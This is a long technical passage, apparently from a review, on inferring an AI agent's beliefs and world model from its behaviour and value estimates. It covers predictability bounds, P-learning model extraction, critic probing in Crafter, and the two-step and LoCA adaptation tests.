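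Assuming grounding, Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability in a changed environment. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some other decision is better under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

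### The medical example

Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system can't observe a patient's type. Two of the types have blood pressure at a certain level. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds every patient's blood pressure at that level.

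Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the training data exactly but make different predictions for the new patients. The table gives each model's predictions once the second drug has fixed blood pressure.

| Patient type | Already at that level? | Model A: treatment 0 / 1 | Model B: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Fails / works | Fails / works |
| 2 | No | Fails / fails | Works / fails |
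| 3 | No | Fails / works | Works / fails |
| 4 | Yes | Works / works | Works / works |
| 5 | No | Fails / works | Works / fails |
| Success rate | | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

A system would choose treatment 1 if it had model A and treatment 0 if it had model B. The models agree about types 1 and 4, because the second drug changes nothing for those types. Nobody has seen the other three types at the new level, so the training data don't constrain what the system believes about them.

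The preference gap is the difference between the utilities that the system expects from the two treatments. Patients already at the level for whom treatment 1 works make up 40% of the whole population, and those for whom treatment 0 works make up 20%. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system believes that treatment 1 would fail for the other 60% of the population and that treatment 0 would work for all of them. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, these beliefs are reversed, and the gap in its favour is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment is worse according to the system's model.

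The same reasoning gives the general result. If a change fixes some variables at the values z, and the agent has no other information about the case, the utility it expects from decision d lies between

E_d[Y|z] P_d(z) and E_d[Y|z] P_d(z) + 1 − P_d(z)

where Y is utility, E_d[Y|z] is its average in the training cases that already had the values z, and P_d(z) is the share of such cases. The observer can rule out a decision if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of another. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. When it fails for every pair of decisions, no decision can be ruled out.

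Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in training. Suppose 80% of patients had been at the required level. Of all patients, 70% were at that level and would be helped by treatment 1, while 30% were at that level and would be helped by treatment 0. Even if treatment 0 worked for the remaining 20% of patients, it would help only 50% overall, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1.

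### More environments and vaguer changes

Data from several environments can narrow the bounds, provided the agent's beliefs are correct in all of them. Suppose a change will set both blood pressure and diet to required values, and only 20% of patients already have both. In a ward where everyone eats the required diet, 60% might have both, so data from that ward would leave 40% of cases unknown instead of 80%. The observer can use the highest lower bound for one decision and the lowest upper bound for another, even if they come from different environments.

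If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the bounds become uninformative. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap between any two decisions could then be as low as −1, whatever the training data, so no decision can be ruled out.

It helps if both the agent and the observer know how common each blood pressure level is in the new population. Bellot and colleagues consider a move to older patients, 90% of whom are at the level in question, compared with 40% in training. They also relax their other assumptions, in one case by letting the agent's beliefs about the training environment be slightly wrong. In another, the agent pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good.

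| What has changed or is uncertain | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fixed | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Blood pressure fixed, agent uses its own measure of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, cause of the difference unknown | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unspecified change to blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

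The figures for slightly wrong beliefs are estimates from sampling, and those for older patients may be lower than necessary. If nothing connects the agent's own measure of health to the recorded outcome, both bounds fall to −1.

Knowledge of causes, by contrast, can tighten the bounds. In the medical example, a patient's hidden type influences both blood pressure and the outcome, so patients who already have the blood pressure in question may not be typical. The bounds are tighter if the agent knows that, among patients who share some recorded characteristic, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome. An agent that doesn't maximise utility exactly is harder to predict, because the observer can rule out a decision only if another is better by a large enough margin.

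### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful. They call a decision fair to a person if the expected outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two expected outcomes.

Suppose people in one group have an average outcome of 0.6 after a decision. The agent must believe this figure if its beliefs are grounded, but it could believe that the same people would have had any average outcome from 0 to 1 in the other group. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the average outcome, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so we can never infer from behaviour that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is even close to fair.

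Whether an agent's behaviour constrains its beliefs about discrimination depends on how discrimination is defined. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour constrains beliefs about direct discrimination, which is measured by setting group membership to each value, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the outcomes.

An agent's behaviour also puts bounds on how much harm it believes its decisions cause. Under the main definition of harm, a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off under a default decision. Suppose the default works for 90% of patients and the agent's choice works for 60%. The choice must harm at least 30% of patients, since that many more would have recovered under the default. It can't harm more than 40%, because it fails for only 40%. A grounded agent must therefore believe that its choice harms between 30% and 40% of patients.

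These limits follow from Bellot and colleagues' definition, but their printed formula gives 50% to 60% because it uses the success rate of the agent's choice instead of the failure rate. The printed formula implies that choosing one perfect treatment over another would harm every patient. Correcting it doesn't affect their broader conclusion that behaviour partly determines perceived harm.

### What the bounds take for granted

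The formulas for these bounds include the effects of each decision but not how often the agent chose it. Once the observer assumes grounding, the log therefore provides evidence about the agent's beliefs mainly by showing how the environment works. In the slippery corridor, an observer who assumed grounding would wrongly conclude that the dry-floor robot believes the true success probability. To infer the robot's actual beliefs, the observer needs a log from the dry floor, where those beliefs were correct, and some reason to think the robot hasn't updated them since.

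The bounds also assume the agent makes consistent choices based on a single causal model, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic for every AI system. Their models exclude feedback loops, and their results assume unlimited data, so estimates from a short log could be wrong. A system that refuses harmful actions regardless of their expected utility would need a different analysis.

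The bounds also allow for every internal model that fits the data, however strange. Under Model B, the system must believe that treatment 0 would work for every patient whose blood pressure the second drug changes, although it works for only a third of them without the drug. An observer with good reason to think such beliefs unlikely could predict more confidently, but that confidence would come from assumptions about how the agent learns, not from the log.

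Bellot and colleagues do not use an AI system's statements about itself. An observer could ask a language model which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug, but the researchers caution that its answer may not match its actual choice.

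## Reading the environment from an agent's value estimates

An agent's value estimates can reveal facts that its actions don't, as the estimate of −5.7 for the corridor's left-hand cell did. A discount on later rewards complicates the calculation only slightly. Suppose the corridor robot is one cell from the charger. It earns a reward of 1 on arrival, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9. A move succeeds with probability p and earns the reward at once. A failed move leaves the robot in the same cell one step later. The value of the cell is therefore V = p + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives

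V = p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

For p = 0.7, V is 0.959. An observer who sees that value can rearrange the formula to p = 0.1V/(1 − 0.9V) and recover p. If p were 0.1, the robot would act the same way, but V would be 0.526.

The calculation also exposes mistaken beliefs. If the robot learned on a dry floor, its estimate in the slippery corridor would still be 0.989, and the observer would recover the 0.9 that the robot wrongly expects. The observer has to know the reward and the discount factor, but doesn't have to assume that the robot's beliefs are correct.

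Reading an agent's value estimates requires more access than observing its behaviour, though it doesn't require access to the agent's activations. The agent calculates these estimates internally and they have no direct effect on the environment, so an outsider can see them only if the agent's owner allows it. Some agents need their value estimates to act. In Q-learning, for example, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. In actor-critic methods, one part of the system (the actor) chooses the actions, while another (the critic) estimates values only to guide the actor's training, so the owner can delete the critic afterwards.

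### Value equivalence

The corridor calculation works because a move has only two possible results. In general, different environments can give the same values. For example, if the only reward in a maze is for reaching the exit, and every move works, the value of a cell under the best policy depends only on its distance from the exit. When two cells are equally far from the exit, you can't tell from the agent's values which of them an action leads to.

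Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this ambiguity with the Bellman operator. The operator takes a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s,A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that π chooses, r is the reward, and S′ is the next state. Two models of an environment are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if T_π v is the same in both models for every policy π and function v in the set. Adding policies or functions can only rule out more models. In an environment with n states and m actions, n functions and m policies are enough to rule out every model except the true one, provided that no function is a weighted sum of the others and that the policies together cover every action in every state.

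An agent's values are more limited than this, because they all come from the rewards it was trained on. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that even if an observer knows the value of every possible policy for one reward function, several models can still fit those values. If the corridor has a clock on the wall that makes no difference to the reward, a model in which the clock runs backwards gives the same values as the true one and leads to the same best policy. This helps engineers who want a simple model to plan with, but it makes it harder to find out what an agent knows.

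The probabilities that do affect reward can be ambiguous too. Suppose a button sends a robot to one of three rooms, where it stays forever and earns 0, 1 or 2 units per step. If the rooms are equally likely, the robot expects to earn 1 unit per step. It would expect the same if it went to the first and third rooms half the time each and never to the second. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that for environments of this kind, knowing the values for every policy and every discount factor doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In this example, knowing the values for a second goal would resolve it. If only the second room gave a reward, of 1 unit per step, the robot would expect to earn 1/3 of a unit per step in the first case and nothing in the second.

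MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games at a very high level, is a practical example of how value-based training can leave gaps in what an agent learns about its environment. It plans with a learned model, but trains that model to predict rewards, values and its own choices rather than the next state. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three simple games and used the agents' models to predict how much reward various policies would earn. The predictions became less accurate as the policies differed more from the one that had collected the training data.

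### P-learning

Early methods for inferring transitions from values dealt with environments where each action has only one possible result. In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) subtracts the immediate reward from an action's value and divides by γ. This gives the value of the next state, which the observer identifies by finding the state with that value. If two states share the value, the method cannot tell them apart, although Adamczyk suggests using several value functions to narrow down the candidates.

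Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) had already used many goals together in *World Value Functions*. They trained an agent to reach every cell of a four-room grid, then solved the equations for all the goals. Some of the inferred moves were wrong because the agent's values weren't close enough to optimal everywhere, but they could avoid these errors by considering only neighbouring cells.

Letcher and colleagues extend the idea to actions with uncertain results, in a method they call P-learning. Q-learning adjusts an agent's values until they fit the environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until it fits them. For a goal g, the two must satisfy the Bellman equation:

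Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M(s′,g), where M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

M(s′,g) is the immediate reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of being there. The observer can calculate M from the agent's values and the known rewards, so only P is unknown. In the corridor, M is 1 for the charger and 0.9 × 0.959 = 0.863 for staying put. The value of pressing "right" is 0.959, which must be a weighted average of those two numbers. The weight on the charger is therefore (0.959 − 0.863)/(1 − 0.863), or 0.7.

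With many goals, these equations form a linear system for each action in each state:

MP = Q

M is now a table with a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. P lists the unknown probabilities, and Q lists the action's value for each goal. Each goal adds an equation. If the table has as many independent rows as there are states, only one P can solve the system. P-learning starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

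P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

The term MP − Q is the difference between the values that the current guess implies and the agent's actual values, and α sets the size of each correction. With a small enough α, the process converges to M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀, where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. The first term is the part of the answer that the agent's values determine, and the second is what remains of the initial guess P₀. The second term disappears when there are enough independent goals. In environments with too many states to list, a neural network can represent P and learn by reducing the same difference, as before without new data from the environment.

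P-learning gives an answer for almost any set of numbers. When there are at least as many goals as states, even an untrained network's values would almost always have a unique best-fitting model. Extracting a model therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned anything, and the evidence has to come from the model's accuracy. The extracted probabilities may not even be valid. If the corridor robot valued its cell at 1.2, which is more than it could ever earn, the formula would give p = −1.5.

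### How many goals it takes

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough to determine the transition function when the agent's values are exact.

| Environment | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states, one certain result for each action | 1 |
| Finitely many states, at most N possible results for each action | N − 1 if the observer knows which results are possible, otherwise 2N − 1 |
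| Finitely many states, any state may follow any other | One for each state |
| Continuous states, certain results | A finite number for some smooth rewards |
| Continuous states, uncertain results | A continuous range of goals |

The figures for finite environments hold for almost all reward functions, but not for some very common ones. A single reward for reaching the exit of a maze is an exception because it gives equally distant cells the same value. Adding a small random amount to the reward in each cell breaks these ties. For continuous states with uncertain results, the proof covers only agents whose policy doesn't depend on the goal.

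Real agents' values are never exact. The error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to the error in the values, but the multiplier can be large if the goals nearly duplicate one another. Even in the corridor, an estimate that is 0.01 too low gives a p of 0.65 instead of 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error would give 0.41, because a failed move then lowers the value so little that V hardly depends on p. Adamczyk derives error bounds that tighten as the discount factor rises, but they assume that the differences between states' values stay the same, and here those differences shrink.

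### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on model-free agents, starting with three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells. In the first version, every move works, and one training goal was enough to recover every transition without error. They had added random noise to the reward so that no two cells would have the same value.

In the windy version, the agent moves in the intended direction half the time and to one side or the other otherwise. The researchers built into the extraction method the constraint that the agent could only stay put or reach one of the four neighbouring cells. The theorem requires four goals for these five possible results. With four goals, routes planned using the extracted model to two new targets achieved a return within about 1% of the best possible.

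In the third version, four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the diagonally opposite room. With 20 goals, the plans came within about 0.1% of the best possible return, although the theorem guarantees success only with 68. Good routes to two targets don't require every transition to be correct, so these results are weaker evidence than the exact recovery in the first version.

The researchers next trained agents on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to bring the fingertip to any of four positions. The agents' value estimates were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was just 0.00012. This is possible partly because the Bellman equation compares the value of an action with the value of the state that follows. If both are too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels. The extraction network also starts by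 predicting that the arm will hardly move, which may already be nearly right over one short time step and may explain part of the low error.

Planning is a better test, because a model in which the arm hardly moved would be useless for it. The researchers used the extracted model to plan for three goals the agent had never trained on: a fingertip position twice as far out, a pair of joint angles, and a pair of joint velocities. The plans were close to optimal for all three. No training reward had depended directly on velocity, but the arm's current velocity affects where the fingertip will be later, so the agent's value estimates had to take it into account. The plans came from the researchers' planner, and the agent itself may have had no way to pursue a velocity goal.

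Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. One agent's goals were four positions, and the other's were four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model. But if four goals leave part of the model undetermined, the extraction procedure has to fill in the rest, and it could introduce the same errors into both models.

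They also trained ten Reacher agents for each of 42 network sizes. Across the networks, the rank correlation between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its extracted model was 0.98. This doesn't show that a better model caused the better performance, because accurate values both help an agent choose well and make it easier to recover the true transitions.

P-learning needs much simpler goals but more access to the agent than the algorithm of Richens and colleagues, which uses only the agent's actions. The agent must also estimate the values of actions and see the full state. Letcher and colleagues haven't tried P-learning on very large finite environments.

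### Editing what a critic sees

Naderi and colleagues use a less mathematical approach that works even when nobody could list all the states. They studied the memoryless agent described earlier, whose value estimate falls as its inventory fills. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, each worth a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it. Gaining or losing a unit of health changes the reward by 0.1. The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method, and examined the critic after 10 billion steps.

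The researchers took situations from recorded games, edited one or two features, and checked whether the critic's values followed the order that the rules of the game imply. For example, an agent can't mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, so they made four versions of each situation, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They counted the critic as correct only if it gave the highest value to the version with both.

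| Features edited | Expected order | Situations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water, thirst, health | Water adds most value when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Visible cows, hunger, health | Cows add most value when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 9,692 | 83.2% |

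Random values would have been correct about 25% of the time in the first two tests and 50% in the third. The researchers excluded situations where the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe, since it could then have mined the diamond anyway.

The critic's use of the inventory can hide what it has learned. An agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, but the critic typically gave the same situation with stone a lower value when the agent had the pickaxe than when it didn't. Someone relying on this comparison would conclude that the critic had not learned the rule, even though the agent collected stone in every evaluation game. The critic gave lower values because a fuller inventory usually means that fewer rewards are left. When the researchers swapped the inventories from early and late in the same game, the late inventory led to a lower value than the early one in both situations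 in 89.1% of games.

This shortcut can be wrong when researchers edit the situation. Adding a pickaxe to the inventory doesn't use up the reward for making one, so it shouldn't lower the agent's expected future reward. But the critic sees the inventory and has no record of past achievements, and in training an agent with a pickaxe had nearly always collected that reward already.

### Why the agent walked into lava

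The value estimates also suggest why the agent often walked into lava, which ended 69.0% of 10,000 recorded games. The figure was 78.0% for games in which the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% for the others. Lava ends the game at once without a penalty, whereas dying slowly from full health can lose the agent up to 0.9 in reward. Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was nearly always low, and in 71.8% of cases the critic's estimate was negative. If a negative estimate was right, ending the game was better for the agent than continuing.

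When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. This fits the explanation that the first agent was avoiding future losses. However, a penalty would also teach a merely careless agent to avoid lava, so the negative estimates are important evidence for this explanation.

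The critic produces those estimates, but the actor chooses the actions, and the two can conflict. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player is meant to collect a coin. In unfamiliar levels, the actor moved as far right as it could, even past a wall. The critic gave the highest value to positions where the agent was touching the wall but hadn't passed it. Someone who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

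### A model of transitions or a good prediction of reward?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. They argue that if it had learned only correlations with reward, a visible diamond would raise its estimate whether or not the agent had an iron pickaxe. The estimate's dependence on the pickaxe rules out a critic that responds to each object separately. But a critic could show the same dependence by learning that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together usually come just before a reward, without representing how mining changes the diamond or the inventory.

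The choice of situations makes this explanation more plausible. In the diamond test, each situation came from the moment before the agent first mined a diamond, when it was already facing one and was a single action away from the reward. The tests with water and food are more demanding because thirst and hunger reduce health only later. But a critic could still learn from experience how much reward usually follows each combination of thirst, health and visible water, without predicting the steps in between.

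An ordering also contains much less information than the values themselves. In the corridor, cells closer to the charger have higher values whether moves succeed 10% or 90% of the time, so a critic could rank every cell correctly even if its values implied a badly wrong success probability. And because the Crafter agent learned from one reward function, even perfect values would not determine the dynamics of anything irrelevant to that reward.

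Changing the reward would be a stronger test. A transition function still predicts what each action does when the goal is new, whereas a prediction of the old reward may not help. The model extracted from the Reacher agent passed such a test when it supported plans for velocity goals. The Crafter study doesn't include such a test, so its results show that the critic combines the right features to predict reward, but not that it can predict the next state.

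## Experiments that change the task and watch the agent adapt

Psychologists changed rewards to find out what animals knew long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and from the next day these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. Food couldn't have strengthened the right turns during the first ten days, so the rats must have learned something about the layout without it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

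They also use the opposite test, which makes a reward worthless. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. An animal learns that two levers each give pellets of a different flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenters pair one flavour with illness. They then offer both levers again but withhold the pellets, so the animal can't learn anything new by pressing. If it avoids the lever that used to give the spoiled flavour, it must have connected that lever with that flavour. An animal that had learned only that both levers were worth pressing would treat them alike, and so would one that had lost its appetite.

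After long training, animals may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. They may still know which flavour each lever gives, but this knowledge no longer affects their choice.

One could test the corridor robot in a similar way by moving the charger to the left-hand end and telling the robot the charger's new position. A robot that knew what its buttons did would go left at once, whereas one that had only learned to press "right" would have to find the charger by trial and error.

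### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the reward once, but the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) makes many small changes, so each person's choices provide hundreds of pieces of evidence. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to screen a 70% of the time and to screen b otherwise, while B usually leads to b. Each screen offers two more options, whose payout probabilities drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning which are best.

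Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on screen b, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because it chose A and then won. A planner raises its estimate of screen b and becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to that screen more often than A does. If its estimate of screen b rises by 0.1, its estimate for B rises by 0.07 and its estimate for A by only 0.03.

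| What happened on the last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switches | Repeats |

These are tendencies, so researchers estimate them from many trials. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both patterns in the group. Winning made 14 of the 17 more likely to repeat their choice, and for ten the effect of winning also depended on the transition, as it does for a planner. When the researchers modelled each person as a mixture of habit and planning, the median weight on planning was 39%.

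### A model-free network that seems to plan

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, applied the idea to an artificial agent. They trained a recurrent network on many related tasks with a model-free method. The network's activations carry over from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. After training, it could learn a new task with its weights fixed, because the training had in effect produced a second learning process in its activations. The review *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that the network behaved like a planner on the two-step task.

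*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, reported the planner's pattern in a network trained with an actor-critic method. When the researchers withheld the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. The network therefore depended on input about whether it had just won, but a habit learner does too, so this result does not distinguish the two.

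### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without predicting where any action leads. They simulated agents on a simpler version of the task, in which the usual transition happens 80% of the time and each screen has one option. One screen pays out with 80% probability and the other with 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time.

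Their "reward-as-cue" agent uses the last result as a signal for its next choice. It learns, by a model-free method, to choose A after a win on screen a or a loss on screen b, and to choose B after a win on b or a loss on a. This rule exactly reproduces the planner's column in the table. A "latent-state" agent does better by keeping a running estimate of which screen is currently rewarding, then choosing A if it is probably a and B if it is probably b. It collected about as much reward as the planner.

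An analysis of several past trials identifies the reward-as-cue agent, because only the most recent trial affects that agent's choice. The same analysis gave very similar results for the latent-state agent and the planner. Akam and colleagues could distinguish those two only by fitting a model of each to the full sequence of choices and comparing the fits.

Even a plain habit learner can show the planner's pattern by accident. In the simpler task, a win on the unusual screen follows 4% of correct first choices but 16% of wrong ones. An agent is more likely to choose wrongly when it has no strong preference, so after such a win it is less likely to repeat its choice, whatever it learned from the trial. Researchers can remove this effect by controlling for whether each choice was correct.

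The original task also gave people little reason to plan. With the best settings for each, a simulated planner won 55.7% of trials and a simulated habit learner 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning had no advantage in this task. In the simpler version, the planner won 64.9% and the habit learner 59.4%. However, a stronger incentive to plan also gives people more reason to find a clever habit.

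The latent-state explanation fits the recurrent network well. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reports experiments supporting the view that the activity of these networks works as a belief state, a running estimate of the agent's situation. The paper uses this view to explain why a network trained by a model-free method looks model-based.

A latent-state agent still carries some information about the transition function. Choosing A when screen a is giving rewards makes sense only if A leads to screen a more often than B does. But the rule is the same whether A leads there 60% or 95% of the time, so, much like a single optimal policy, it reveals which action is more likely to lead there but not how likely.

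### Reversing the transitions

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced a version of the task in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that A starts leading mostly to b. A fixed rule that links the rewarded screen to an action picks the wrong action after each reversal, whereas a planner can update its transition probabilities and keep planning. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which a cue announces each reversal.

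A network trained through many reversals might still learn a larger fixed rule, with separate entries for the two directions. But to apply that rule, it would have to track which direction currently held, so it would have up-to-date information about the transitions even if it never used that information to simulate a future trial.

Versions with fixed transitions are still common in research on people. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) kept the transitions at 80/20 for all 500 trials, and its participants knew how the task worked. Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence of planning in people who have had the transitions explained to them. They worry more about animals with long training, which have plenty of time to discover a shortcut. A network trained for many thousands of trials also has time to discover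 one.

### Changing rewards versus changing transitions

An agent can also adapt to a new reward by using predictions that contain less than a full transition function. The successor representation stores, for each state s, how often the agent expects to visit every other state s′, with later visits counting for less:

M(s,s′) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount factor, and the agent follows its usual policy throughout. The value of a state is then a weighted sum of the rewards r:

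V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′)

*Reward Bases* points out that if a reward changes, the agent can put the new reward into this sum and immediately get the correct values for its policy. If a transition changes, M is out of date. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this representation to explain how the learning mechanisms of model-free agents can produce choices that look model-based.

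In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this difference. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of the same kind, in which participants first see two sequences of pictures, say 1→3→5 followed by a reward of 10, and 2→4→6 followed by a reward of 1. They should prefer to start at picture 1. The experimenters then show only the sequences from pictures 3 and 4 onward, and swap either the rewards, so that 5 now brings 1 and 6 brings 10, or the transitions, so that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Both changes make picture 2 the better start, but participants never see pictures 1 and 2 again before they choose.

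| What the agent has stored | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value of each picture | 1 | 1 |
| A successor representation | 2 | 1 |
| A full transition function | 2 | 2 |

After the transitions swap, the successor representation has a correct prediction for picture 3, but its prediction for picture 1 still includes a visit to picture 5. An agent with the transition function can combine 1→3 with the new 3→6. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. An agent using only stored values or a full transition function would not show this difference. People still adapted partly to changed transitions, so they probably used more than a successor representation. An agent could also pass the transition test by replaying its memories of 1→3 before the final choice to correct its predictions.

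An agent that fails this test may still contain the old transition probabilities. If T is the table of transitions under the agent's policy, then M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹. Anyone who could read M could calculate T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, but the agent doesn't do this calculation. T also covers only what happens under that policy, so for a corridor robot that always presses "right", it contains nothing about the "left" button.

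This dependence on past behaviour also matters for latent learning, because two rats that explored the same maze differently would have different successor representations. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models latent learning with these representations.

### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned these ideas into a test for reinforcement-learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, and a one-way passage around T1 that an agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

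- The agent trains everywhere until it stops improving. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so from most places it should go to T1.
- The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent always starts inside the one-way passage, so it can discover the change but can't see the rest of the environment.
- The agent can start elsewhere again. From most places it should now go to T2.

An agent that can combine the new reward with what it learned earlier will head for T2 at the start of the third phase. The researchers regularly pause training, start the agent about halfway between the end points, and record the fraction f of attempts in which it reaches T2 in time. The score, or regret, is

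Σ (1 − fᵢ) × (training steps between evaluations)

For example, if an agent is evaluated every 1,000 steps and reaches T2 in none of its attempts at the first evaluation, half at the second and all at the third, its regret is 1,500 steps. An agent that reached T2 in every attempt at all three evaluations would have a regret of zero.

In a small grid, an agent that learned a transition function and planned fully with it had zero regret, a perfect score, even when it was made to learn ten times more slowly, so fast learning doesn't explain the score. Two model-free methods, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, had regrets of about 14,900 and 39,500 steps. Ordinary training speed doesn't reliably separate model-based from model-free agents, because without the test's first two phases, Sarsa(λ) learned about as fast as a model-based agent that had to cope with irrelevant information.

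Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model, on a version of the MountainCar task. MuZero adapted faster than the model-free agent Sarsa(λ), with a best regret of 2,240 steps compared with 7,300, but it still needed a good deal of practice.

Part of the reason may be that some models depend on the agent's old policy. In the grid, regret was about 1,700 steps for an agent that predicted one step ahead, but 24,900 and 34,800 for agents that predicted the result of two and five steps of their usual behaviour. These multi-step predictions were still based on the agent heading for T1. A successor representation learned in the first phase would probably fail too, because the old policy would hardly ever lead to T2 from most of the grid.

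### Why agents with models failed to adapt

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if its average reward is close to the best possible in both of the first two phases, when evaluated from starting points anywhere in the environment. If it never masters the first phase, the test is inconclusive.

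They first compared three simple agents that all learned a model and did equally well in the first phase. The only one that passed predicted one step at a time and used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, including ones it hadn't visited recently. Another agent had the same kind of model but updated only the state it was in, so the lower reward never changed its values for states outside the passage. The third predicted two steps ahead under its old policy.

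The two agents that failed earned less in the second phase than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward, while the two agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A higher reward after a change therefore does not always mean that an agent knows more about its environment.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two prominent model-based systems of the time, also failed, in a task of moving a simulated arm. Both learn from a store of past experience. When DreamerV2 kept its old experience, it continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the store between phases, it learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet's results were similar.

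These errors were in the predicted rewards, so the failures don't show that either system had lost its knowledge of how the arm moves. To pass, an agent must learn the new reward, remember the old ones, know the transitions and plan with all of them, and it fails if any of these steps goes wrong. Experimenters can sometimes vary one step alone, as when they give a Sokoban-playing network extra computation time.

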